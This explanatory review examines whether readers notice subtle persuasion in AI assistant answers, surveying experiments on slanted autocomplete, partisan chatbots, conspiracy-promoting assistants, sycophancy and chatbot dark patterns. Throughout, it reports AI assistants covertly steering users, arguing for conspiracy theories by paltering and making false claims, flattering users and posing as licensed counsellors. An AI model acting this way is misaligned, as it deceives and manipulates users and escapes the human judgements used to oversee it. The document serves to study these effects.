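# Can human readers detect subtle persuasion in AI assistant answers?

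## What counts as noticing persuasion, and how it is measured

People use answers from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to form opinions, choose products and make practical decisions. An answer may favour one conclusion without making this explicit. Sometimes this results from how the developer trained the underlying language model. Sometimes a business that deploys the assistant has given it a goal hidden from the user, such as promoting a product. An assistant may also favour whatever the user already seems to think, which is called sycophancy. Researchers run experiments to test whether readers notice these slants. The results matter for AI safety as well as consumer protection, because developers train and supervise these systems partly through human judgements of their answers, and those judgements cannot correct a slant that the judges miss.

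Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to replace an old gas boiler with a heat pump, an electric device that draws heat from the outside air. One possible answer runs:

> A heat pump costs considerably more to install than a new gas boiler. Many older houses need larger radiators or better insulation before a heat pump works well. The outdoor unit takes up space and makes some noise. A new boiler usually fits the existing pipework, and an engineer can often install it in a day.

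Another runs:

> A heat pump costs much more to install than a new gas boiler, and many older houses need larger radiators or better insulation first. But it delivers about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so it may cost less to run, depending on local electricity and gas prices. It burns no fuel in the house, and some governments pay part of the installation cost. A heat-loss survey will show how well your house suits one.

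Every sentence in the first answer is true, and its two most important points also appear in the second. The problem is that the first answer leaves out running costs and grants, and doesn't suggest that the choice depends on the house.

### Slant, persuasion and manipulation

Slant is selection, emphasis or wording in an answer that favours one conclusion. It can consist entirely of omissions, which a reader can't find by checking each sentence. To notice them, a reader has to know roughly what a full answer would contain, and someone who knows that has less need to ask the question.

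An answer can reach a firm conclusion without being slanted, as when an assistant says smoking damages the lungs because the evidence shows that it does. Calling an answer slanted therefore requires a judgement about what the evidence supports, and people disagree about that. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by instructing a model to favour some conclusion, so they know which answers to count as slanted without having to judge the text. Judging finished text is hard even for specialists. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), two members of the research team labelled 100 chatbot replies for manipulative tactics and hidden incentives. Their agreement ranged from 0.35 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a language model did the same labelling, its agreement with them was barely above chance (0.01 to 0.11).

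Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, including by giving reasons the person can inspect. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or by exploiting a weakness in judgment, as flattery and false urgency do. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) limits persuasion to offering reasons that people can examine and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process through deception. Smith and colleagues let the two overlap. The overlapping usage fits the experiments better, since an assistant with a hidden goal may well give reasons that stand up to inspection, even though the user cannot inspect why it chose those reasons and no others.

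A careful reader can notice that the boiler answer is slanted, but from the text alone can only guess whether anyone intended the slant. If a boiler manufacturer had told the assistant to favour boilers, the answer would be manipulation. But the model could have produced the same words because it picked up a bias from its training data, without anyone intending it.

### Noticing, awareness of influence, and resistance

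Reports on this subject often conflate three outcomes that should be measured separately. Noticing means reporting that an answer was slanted or pushing toward something. Awareness of influence means recognising that one's own view or choice changed. Resistance means keeping one's view or choice despite the persuasion, whether or not one noticed it.

Noticing a slant, knowing that it changed one's mind, and resisting it can each occur without the others. A landlord who had half decided on a heat pump reads the first answer above, remarks that it seems down on heat pumps, and orders a boiler, convinced that she had always meant to. She noticed the slant but did not resist it, and she does not know that it moved her. A first-time buyer reads the same answer, says that it changed his mind, and thanks the assistant for being so fair. He knows the answer influenced him but did not see the slant.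 A third reader, who has already signed a contract with a heat pump installer, skims the answer, finds nothing odd in it and goes ahead as planned. This reader resisted the slant without noticing it.

Smith and colleagues argue that awareness alone is a poor test of whether protections against manipulation work, because a user may recognise that an agent is manipulative and follow its advice anyway, or reject the advice without ever identifying the manipulation. Researchers also cannot conclude from a low rate of noticing that the persuasion worked, or from a small average change in belief that anyone noticed it.

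Awareness of influence is the hardest of the three to measure because it presupposes that some influence took place. A researcher has to compare what people say about their own views with a measured change in those views. People can deny a shift that was measured, or credit the assistant with a view they already held. Smith and colleagues asked participants to describe in their own words whether their opinion had changed and why, but treated the replies as exploratory and left them out of the formal analysis.

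### The usual experiment

Most experiments in this field have the same basic design, and the one Smith and colleagues ran with 488 American adults is a good example. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

Participants first gave baseline ratings of eight statements on two sliders from 0 to 100, one for how true the statement seemed and one for how confident they felt. The software then picked two to four topics that the participant had rated low, and the participant chose the one they would be most likely to raise with a chatbot.

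Smith and colleagues then randomly assigned participants to groups so that the groups would be alike in everything except the treatment, and a later difference between them would have only one likely cause. They gave everyone the same slanted assistant and varied whether the screen displayed warnings about it, which isolates the effect of the warnings. Some other experiments measure the effect of the slant itself by comparing a slanted assistant with an unslanted one.

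The assistant had a hidden instruction to steer the conversation toward a harmful aim related to the topic, such as high-risk decisions when someone asked about managing money. Participants sent seven to ten messages and then rated the original statement again. The difference between the two ratings measured belief change. Other experiments record a choice instead, such as which product the person picks.

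Participants then rated the assistant's intentions and reliability, rated its advice on several measures, including whether it was "biased toward a particular conclusion" (from 1 to 7), and wrote down what they thought the assistant had been trying to achieve. After that, the researchers debriefed them and revealed the hidden aim, as is ethically required when a study has deceived people. Smith and colleagues then asked the same questions again.

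Researchers choose how blatant the assistant is, which partly determines how many people notice the persuasion. In twelve preliminary interviews, Smith and colleagues found that participants often recognised the first version's intent unaided, so they made the assistant subtler for the main study. A noticing rate therefore describes one assistant under one set of instructions, rather than a fixed human ability.

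Participants without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points toward the assistant's aim, but some of that movement may not have come from persuasion. They were discussing topics they had just rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise somewhat when people are asked again, even if nothing happens in between. The two groups can still be compared because both started from low ratings, but measuring how much of the movement came from persuasion would require another group that talked to an honest assistant.

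### How the question shapes the answer

The wording of the bias question affects the results. A closed question ("Did you notice any bias?") suggests bias to people who had not thought of it, and some will say yes to be safe. An open question ("What was the assistant trying to achieve?") avoids this, but it misses people who found the answer pushy and did not think that worth writing down. Researchers must also decide which replies count as noticing persuasion. "It wanted me to buy a boiler" is clear enough, but "It was helping me choose a boiler" could come from a reader who noticed no persuasion or from one who noticed it and was too polite to say so.

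Researchers can make a closed question a stricter test by also asking for specifics, which people with only a vague suspicion will struggle to give. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had participants choose a book with an AI shopping assistant and asked whether they had noticed any bias. Those who said yes were then asked to pick out the favoured books.

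Rating scales raise a different difficulty, because an average rating does not show how many people noticed anything. Before the debriefing, participants in Smith and colleagues' study who had received no warning rated the advice 4.30 out of 7 for bias on average, slightly above the midpoint. Those who agreed that the advice was "biased toward a particular conclusion" may have meant little more than that it contained a recommendation.

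The order of the questions also matters. Those participants completed the bias rating before the open question about the assistant's aim, so the rating had already prompted them to think about bias. Asking the open question first would have avoided this.

When participants give their ratings matters most. After the researchers revealed the hidden aim, the same participants' average bias rating rose from 4.30 to 5.28, although the advice was identical. The rise was only 0.30 among participants who had seen warnings during the conversation and so had less to learn from the reveal. Ratings taken after the reveal mostly reflect whether people accept what the researchers have just told them, so only answers given beforehand can be used to measure what people notice on their own.

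### Hits, false alarms and d′

Even if a question is well timed and well worded, the share of readers who call a slanted answer biased doesn't show whether they can detect the slant. Suppose 22% do. If nobody says the same of a balanced answer, some readers probably noticed the slant, but if 22% do, the readers cannot tell the two apart. Researchers can separate these cases with two measures from signal detection theory, which was first developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar. The hit rate is the share of slanted answers that readers flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of balanced answers that they wrongly flag.

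The theory pictures each answer as producing some level of suspicion in the reader. Sound answers produce varying amounts, spread in a bell curve around an average. Slanted answers produce a similar curve with a higher average, and the two curves overlap. The reader flags an answer when suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

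d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into its position on the normal curve. A proportion of 50% has a z of zero, and smaller proportions have negative values. A reader who flags slanted and sound answers at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is.

A hypothetical reader flags 22% of slanted answers and 10% of sound ones. After a warning that the assistant may be biased, the reader flags 50% of slanted answers and 30% of sound ones.

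| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 22% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| z(hit rate) | −0.77 | 0.00 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −1.28 | −0.52 |
| d′ | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The hit rate has more than doubled, but d′ has hardly changed. The reader's threshold has dropped from 1.28 to 0.52 standard deviations above the average sound answer, so the reader now flags more answers, both slanted and sound, but distinguishes them no better than before. Reporting only the hit rate would therefore make the warning look successful. A d′ of about 0.5 is also low. A reader with that d′ who saw one slanted and one sound answer side by side would pick out the slanted one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 92% for a d′ of 2.

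A lower threshold may still be useful. If 100 of every 1,000 answers are slanted, the reader flags 22 of them before the warning, along with 90 sound ones. After the warning, the reader flags 50 slanted answers and 270 sound ones, which means 28 more slanted answers caught and 180 more false alarms. The extra false alarms are acceptable if a missed slant does serious damage and a flag only prompts a second look, but not if they lead people to discount good advice.

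A study in which every participant gets a slanted assistant cannot yield d′, because it has no false alarm rate. Smith and colleagues' experiment had no honest assistant for comparison, so a higher bias rating could reflect sharper judgement or a general rise in suspicion. Salvi and colleagues' study comes closer to providing a false alarm rate. Of the participants whose assistant argued for sponsored books, 22.3% reported bias, compared with 10.7% of those whose assistant only listed such books first. But listing them first also favours them, so the 10.7% is not a clean false alarm rate.

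One limit of d′ is that its formula assumes both curves have the same spread. Also, when each participant judges a single answer, as in most of these experiments, d′ describes the group, not individual readers. Pooling people with different thresholds tends to make the group look less discerning than its members are.

### Two starting points from psychology

Two bodies of work shape what researchers expect to find, and the older comes from marketing. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that earlier theories had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe this knowledge as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics and their assumptions about marketers' goals. On this account, recognizing a tactic changes what the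 message means. If a shop assistant compliments a customer who is trying on a coat, the customer can discount the compliment once they recognize it as a sales technique. Coping includes more than resistance, however, because the customer may recognize the technique and still want the coat.

The evidence broadly supports the model. According to *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, most studies find that persuasion knowledge increases coping and makes people think less well of the marketer, but results vary considerably. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers on telling audiences that content is sponsored, and found that disclosure increased recognition and resistance and made the content less credible. Nearly all of this research concerns advertising, which people have long experience of recognising, but an assistant's answer to a question about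 boilers has few of the familiar signs of a sales pitch.

The other starting point is epistemic vigilance, a term that Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues introduced in a 2010 paper of that name. They argue that humans have evolved mental mechanisms to manage the risk of error and deceit that comes with depending on others for most of what they know. Some of these mechanisms assess whether the source is competent and well disposed toward the listener. Others assess the content, chiefly by checking it against what the listener already believes. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than commentators assume, and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail.

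According to the persuasion knowledge model, a reader who does not recognise the tactic in a slanted answer has little defence against it. The vigilance account allows readers to resist a tactic they haven't noticed, because they may reject a conclusion that conflicts with what they already think. That defence should be strong on topics where readers hold firm views and weak where they hold none, such as the relative merits of heating systems. If the answer consists of true sentences, checking its content will also catch very little. Readers are then left with their opinion of the source, and most people who consult an assistant have already decided that it is worth asking.

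## Experiments with slanted answers on political and social questions

In these experiments, participants are not told that the assistant favors one side, and afterwards they answer a questionnaire about what they thought of it. The results show fairly consistently that opinions change. They provide much less evidence about how many people notice the slant, mainly because of what the questionnaires covered and whom the researchers compared.

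### Slanted suggestions while writing

The design goes back to *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The rest used an editor that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept the suggestions by pressing tab. For some of these participants, the researchers had set the model behind the editor, GPT-3, to argue that social media is good for society, and for others that it is bad.

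Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The effect partly carried over into a later survey, in which 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, against 35% of the unaided group. The survey shifts were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction.

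To find out whether participants had noticed the slant, Jakesch and colleagues asked how much they agreed with two statements: "The writing assistant's suggestions were reasonable and balanced" and "The writing assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument." Of the participants whose own view matched the slant of the suggestions, 10% said the suggestions were not balanced, compared with 30% of those whose view the suggestions contradicted. More than half of the latter group still called them balanced.

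These figures are weaker evidence that participants failed to notice the slant than they seem. The statement about balance combines two judgements, so someone who found the suggestions sensible but one-sided had no good way to answer. It also appeared among questions about how useful, understanding and knowledgeable the assistant was, and satisfied users may have just kept agreeing. The suggestions were also not all one-sided. Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences supported the intended side, but when the model completed a sentence that the participant had begun, only 62% did, and another 19% argued both ways. Finally, the unaided group had no assistant to rate, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with the 10% and the 30%.

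About a third of the participants who shared the assistant's view agreed that it had influenced them, as did about a fifth of the others. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of the influence. But a shift of 0.2 standard deviations could occur even if most people hadn't changed their minds, and then most of the denials would be correct. The denials are harder to believe for the posts, where the effect was 0.5.

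The researchers could not check individual cases because they had not recorded participants' opinions before the task. They worried that stating an opinion would commit people to it, so they asked afterwards what participants had thought beforehand. A participant whom the assistant had persuaded might sincerely remember having agreed with it all along, and would then be counted as someone who already shared its view.

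When asked what the study was about, around 14% of participants mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. This awareness may have inflated the measured opinion shift, since people sometimes give the answers they think researchers want. It cannot explain why so few reported imbalance, because anyone who had guessed the purpose would have been looking for it.

### A larger test, with warnings

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some received pro-testing suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5,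 and others read a fixed list of AI-written arguments for testing before writing. The survey afterwards mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the study's purpose.

People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who wrote unaided. Attitudes also shifted among the approximately 30% of them who accepted none of the suggested words. The fixed list had a weaker effect, so exposure to the arguments does not fully explain the shift, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their stated attitude to fit what they have just written, infer their attitude from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

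Reading the fixed list is closer to reading ordinary AI answers, and the list changed people's views less. The half-point shift is therefore better evidence about writing tools than about chatbots.

The second experiment measured how each person's opinion changed, which was the main thing missing from the 2023 design. Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. Participants then wrote about one of four topics with help from GPT-4. Its suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. Participants' attitudes again moved toward the positions the suggestions favored, while the control group's did not.

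Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example of what participants saw. Someone typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the Eighth Amendment bans cruel and unusual punishment. That sentence is unremarkable, and many Americans would write it unprompted. The slant exists only across the series of suggestions, which the writer sees one at a time.

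Roughly three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". This is the same phrase used in 2023, and it has the same drawbacks. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments. These denials are more informative here because the second experiment recorded participants' prior opinions, so there is something to compare the denials with. Neuroscience News overstates the finding in its summary by calling participants "completely unaware" of the influence, since the abstract claims this only of a majority.

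In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes a statement by Mor Naaman, the senior author, that "nothing helped." The experiment spread 1,097 people over several groups and four topics, so it could have missed a small benefit, but the researchers had expected a clear one because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

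A general warning alerts writers to a problem with the suggestions but doesn't supply the missing arguments. Writers who accept the warning still have to work out how far to correct, and in which direction. Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning may need to appear alongside each biased suggestion. Other researchers have tested that idea, with mixed results.

### Chatbots with a party line

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, used conversation instead of autocomplete. They gave each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them which. In one task, participants asked it about obscure issues such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage with stricter rules on divorce. In the other, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, education, veterans'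 services and welfare. They submitted a draft budget to the chatbot, discussed its feedback and revised the draft.

People moved toward the chatbot's side in most comparisons, often against their own party's position. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

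Fisher and colleagues also found no clear difference between the biased chatbots and the neutral one in their use of persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or repetition. A reader watching for these techniques would have found about as many in all three. The chatbots differed in how they framed issues, with the conservative one referring to keeping citizens safe and honouring veterans, and the liberal one to an equitable society.

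After both tasks, participants said whether they thought the model was biased. Of those who had used a biased model, 54% answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". This is far higher than the share who disputed the word "balanced" in the autocomplete studies, probably partly because this question asked about bias directly. It is also close to the 50% expected if people answered yes or no at random.

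The neutral group's answers could have shown whether the 54% reflects detection. If 20% of that group had called their chatbot biased, d′ would be about 0.9, and if 54% had, it would be zero. But Fisher and colleagues were interested only in bias that people missed, and they disregarded those answers in their analysis.

The study tested whether noticing the bias protected people from it, and found no significant difference between those who noticed and those who did not. This is the most direct evidence in this group of studies on whether noticing leads to resistance, but it is weak because only about 100 people noticed, spread over two parties and two directions of bias. The people who noticed may also have been those with the most room to shift, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. A Democrat facing the conservative chatbot, for example, probably has more reason to notice the bias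 than a Republican does, and also has further to move. Noticing could therefore help people resist even if the two groups look alike. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge both the low statistical power and the risk of bias from a measure taken after the conversation.

### When the neutral assistant leans too

Measuring readers' false alarm rate requires an assistant with no slant, which is hard to provide. Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on topics that liberals usually favour, so participants who used it and called it biased may have been right.

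An experiment with spoken conversation had the same difficulty. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in Britain to rate from 0 to 10 whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. In some conversations the researchers told the model to hold one of the two positions, and in others they gave it no position. They never told it to persuade. A control group recorded their own thoughts without AI.

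Compared with that group, people who heard the case that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points toward that view, and people who heard the opposite case moved 0.38 points the other way. The assistant with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points toward the "not far enough" view, so its unrequested slant had about as much effect as the deliberate slant against that view.

The model also hedged and changed the subject more often when it argued that feminism had gone too far than when it argued the other assigned position. It engaged with participants' reasons in 92% of conversations with people who agreed with it, but in only 25% of those with people who disagreed. An attentive listener might have noticed this evasion. But participants rated the two assistants about equally persuasive even though one had moved opinions more than twice as far as the other, so people's impressions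 of how persuasive an assistant was are evidently a poor guide to how much it moved them.

The questions after the conversation covered persuasiveness, agreement, novelty and how people felt, but not whether the assistant had leaned. Frantzi and colleagues' conclusion that influence of this kind is largely invisible to users therefore goes beyond what they measured. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), voters talked with three language models that consistently favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and many enjoyed it, including people whose leaning had changed. Concluding from this that they missed the slant would also go beyond the evidence, because people can enjoy arguing with an assistant whose politics are obvious.

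### One-sided cases for and against conspiracy theories

The experiments described so far concern questions on which reasonable people differ. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) covers conspiracy theories, where one side is usually wrong. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an assistant that argued either for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the assistant argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant.

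An automated fact-check found that 26.5% of the claims for the theories were false, compared with 11.8% of the claims against them. Participants nonetheless rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), and found the assistant that made them more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against the theories.

Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more after the misleading one, by 0.52 points against 0.37 on a seven-point scale. This difference is fragile, because it just missed significance in the second experiment and was reversed in a pooled analysis in the same paper, where the assistant that argued against the theories got better ratings and more trust. It is safer to conclude that the assistant lost little or no trust by misleading people.

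Participants also rated how biased the assistant seemed, and both versions scored near the middle of the scale. Both assistants had instructions to argue one side and deserved the same score, so the equal scores don't show that participants failed to notice slant. But participants failed to tell the mostly sound case from the less sound one, even though the consent form had given everyone a mild warning that information in the study might not be accurate.

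The third experiment is more relevant to slant, because Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in favour of the theories dropped to 5.9%. Belief still rose by 4.6 points on average, even though the model declined to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it selected suggestive facts and left out their context, which the researchers call paltering. Checking each sentence would not reveal this kind of slant, just as it would not in the boiler answer that mentions only the drawbacks of heat pumps.

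The effect also appears with some newer models. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory read that the AI might have lied to them. They then had a second conversation, in which another assistant rebutted the false claims one by one. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, ending lower than it had been before the first conversation. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' debriefing, by contrast, had no effect. The rebuttal may have worked better because it replaced the bad arguments, which a notice of bias does not do. The topics also differed, and an opinion on the death penalty can't be corrected the way a false claim about chemtrails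 can. Some of Costello and colleagues' participants may also have lowered their ratings because they had just confirmed in writing that they had probably seen false claims, and knew what answer was expected.

### Slant toward the reader's own view

In all these experiments, the researchers either chose which side the assistant took or left the model's own leaning in place, whereas a sycophantic assistant takes the user's side.

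Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot treated the user's behaviour as justified and the other as unjustified. People who used the approving version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. In an extended version of the paper published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants.

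When participants wrote down their impressions, some called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "free from bias". Nobody had asked them about bias, so these comments are stronger evidence than agreement with a ready-made statement. But people used such words about equally often for the disapproving chatbot. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) cites the finding but omits this detail. In the live conversations, the disapproving chatbot was also slanted, since it had instructions to find fault. The result shows that people could not tell, or did not mention, that either chatbot's stance was set in advance, but it does not show how they would have described a fair chatbot.

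*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. The topics included gun control and abortion, and participants rated their position and their certainty before they talked to a chatbot, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. If the two kinds were about equally one-sided, these ratings reflected whether the chatbot disagreed with the participant rather than how slanted it was.

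These results may differ from those of Cheng and colleagues because the subject is different. Cheng and colleagues recruited people with ambiguous conflicts, who may have half expected to hear that they were in the wrong, while someone with a settled view on abortion doesn't expect to hear that.

Two psychological accounts of how people defend themselves against persuasion suggest that they should be less guarded when an assistant agrees with them. Under epistemic vigilance, people test a message mainly against what they already believe, so they readily accept one that agrees with them. Under the persuasion knowledge model, they become guarded when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them, and an assistant that endorses their position does not appear to be doing so. It can still make them surer of that position or push them further in the same direction. Its omissions are also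 harder to spot, because an answer slanted toward the reader's view leaves out the case against it, which is usually the part the reader knows least well. Jakesch and colleagues' figures fit this pattern, with 10% of participants reporting imbalance when the assistant agreed with them and 30% when it did not.

When readers agree with a slanted answer, d′ may even be negative. A balanced answer on gun control contains some points that a committed reader rejects, while an answer slanted toward that reader's view contains none. If disagreement arouses suspicion, the reader will flag the balanced answer as biased more often than the slanted one. None of these experiments tested this directly. A direct test would ask the same question about bias for an assistant that agrees with the reader, one that disagrees and one that is balanced. It would also show whether readers who disagree with an assistant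 are better at detecting slant or just more likely to report it.

Rathje and colleagues separated two components of sycophancy and found that one-sided facts accounted for the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. Similarly, Frantzi and colleagues found that sycophancy in spoken conversations was associated with warmer feelings about the assistant but not with larger changes of opinion. That comparison is weak because roughly nine in ten conversations were sycophantic, leaving few others for comparison. Still, both results suggest that a reader who learns to discount flattery would remain exposed to the selection of facts that comes with it.

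Flattery is difficult to discount. Requarth recounts a 1997 experiment in which B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised them. They repeatedly told some players that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played. Those players still felt better about themselves than players who received generic feedback, and they rated both their own performance and the computer more highly.

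## Studies that ask readers directly to look for slant

Participants in a hidden-slant experiment may fail to report a slant because they cannot see it or because they are not looking for it. Surveys and rating studies help separate these explanations by asking people to judge an answer for bias or manipulation as they read it. If readers still see nothing wrong, inattention is unlikely to be the reason.

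### Ratings of political slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked 24 language models from eight companies 30 political questions. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which models had written them, and made 180,126 judgements. Respondents said whether an answer was slanted and in which direction, and the researchers averaged these judgements to score each model, as Hall explains in *AI’s Political Architecture*.

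Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw it in the models of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. If respondents had seen bias only in answers they disliked, Democrats would have called the left-leaning answers neutral. The parties agreed less when the researchers repeated the exercise in late summer 2025, with Democrats seeing a left-leaning slant in three of five major models.

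The scores are averages, so a model can score as left-leaning even if most raters did not see a left-leaning slant. This would happen if 40% of raters said an answer leans left, 20% said it leans right and 40% said neither.

One of the answers, from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, argued that the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and respondents rated it as left-leaning. But it stated its conclusion outright, so respondents did not have to notice the omissions to recognize the slant.

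When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, respondents rated the answers as less biased and better, and trusted them more. These answers also used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often. Readers may have been responding to those words rather than to a fairer selection of arguments. If so, a slanted answer that included the same words could get a similar rating.

Hall acknowledges that people may see a wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted. The researchers mostly avoided this problem by choosing questions that depend on values, where Hall argues that no objectively unbiased answer exists. The ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to whether the public will trust a model, but nobody can tell whether a respondent who called an answer neutral had missed a slant.

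### Bias in answers that readers dislike

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, came close to the test that the sycophancy experiments lacked, in which people rate answers that agree with them, disagree with them or give both sides. They recruited 7,434 Americans, who each gave their position on four political issues and rated one answer per issue. Some answers were the models' usual ones. For others, the researchers had GPT-5.4 argue one side as fact or give each side a paragraph of equal length. Participants did not know how the researchers had produced the answers.

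On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was about 0.75 for answers that took the participant's side, just under 0.7 for balanced answers, and below 0.5 for answers that took the other side. Fairness ratings were at most 2% lower for balanced answers than for answers that gave only the participant's side. Using these ratings to detect slant would therefore give a d′ near zero whenever the slant favoured the reader.

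Ratings of approval, fairness and bias against the reader's view rose and fell together, so Stray and colleagues conclude that they reflect a single underlying attitude, which they call ideologically motivated approval. If so, a question about bias partly measures whether people like the answer. Participants' comments are consistent with this. Of those who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 45% complained that it was one-sided, and of those who strongly liked a one-sided answer, 14% praised it for presenting both sides. A language model sorted the comments, so some may be misclassified, and people strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers. But some participants objected to balance itself, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

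This makes it harder to interpret findings such as the one in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), which studied a chatbot that gives voting advice. The further right participants placed themselves, the more likely they were to see bias in the chatbot, with the odds rising by 32% for each step on the scale. The chatbot may have leaned left, or people on the right may distrust chatbots in general. General distrust does not seem to explain Stray and colleagues' results, because conservatives and liberals approved of the balanced answers almost equally (0.68 and 0.69), but conservatives approved of GPT's usual answers less than liberals did (0.60 and 0.72).

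Such scores also go out of date quickly. Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, had the strongest left-leaning score in Hall's late-summer results, but was the only one of five models without a liberal lean in Stray and colleagues' study. That study used a newer version of Grok, different questions and a different measure, any of which could explain the change.

### Manipulative replies that pass for ordinary help

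*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, on a wider range of manipulation than political slant. The researchers adapted the idea of dark patterns, which are website designs that trick or pressure people into choices. For each of 11 patterns, they used a real incident to write two replies to the same request, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants read both and said which, if either, felt manipulative or deceptive.

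| Pattern | What the reply did | Participants who recognised it (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated intimacy | Turned a role-play with a 14-year-old sexual | 31 |
| Brand favouritism | Added product listings to advice on lighting and sleep | 31 |
| Simulated authority | Posed as a licensed counsellor | 29 |
| Interaction padding | Explained a simple coding bug at great length | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | Gave an inflated estimate of the user's IQ | 17 |
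| Opaque training data | Summarised a paywalled article | 15 |

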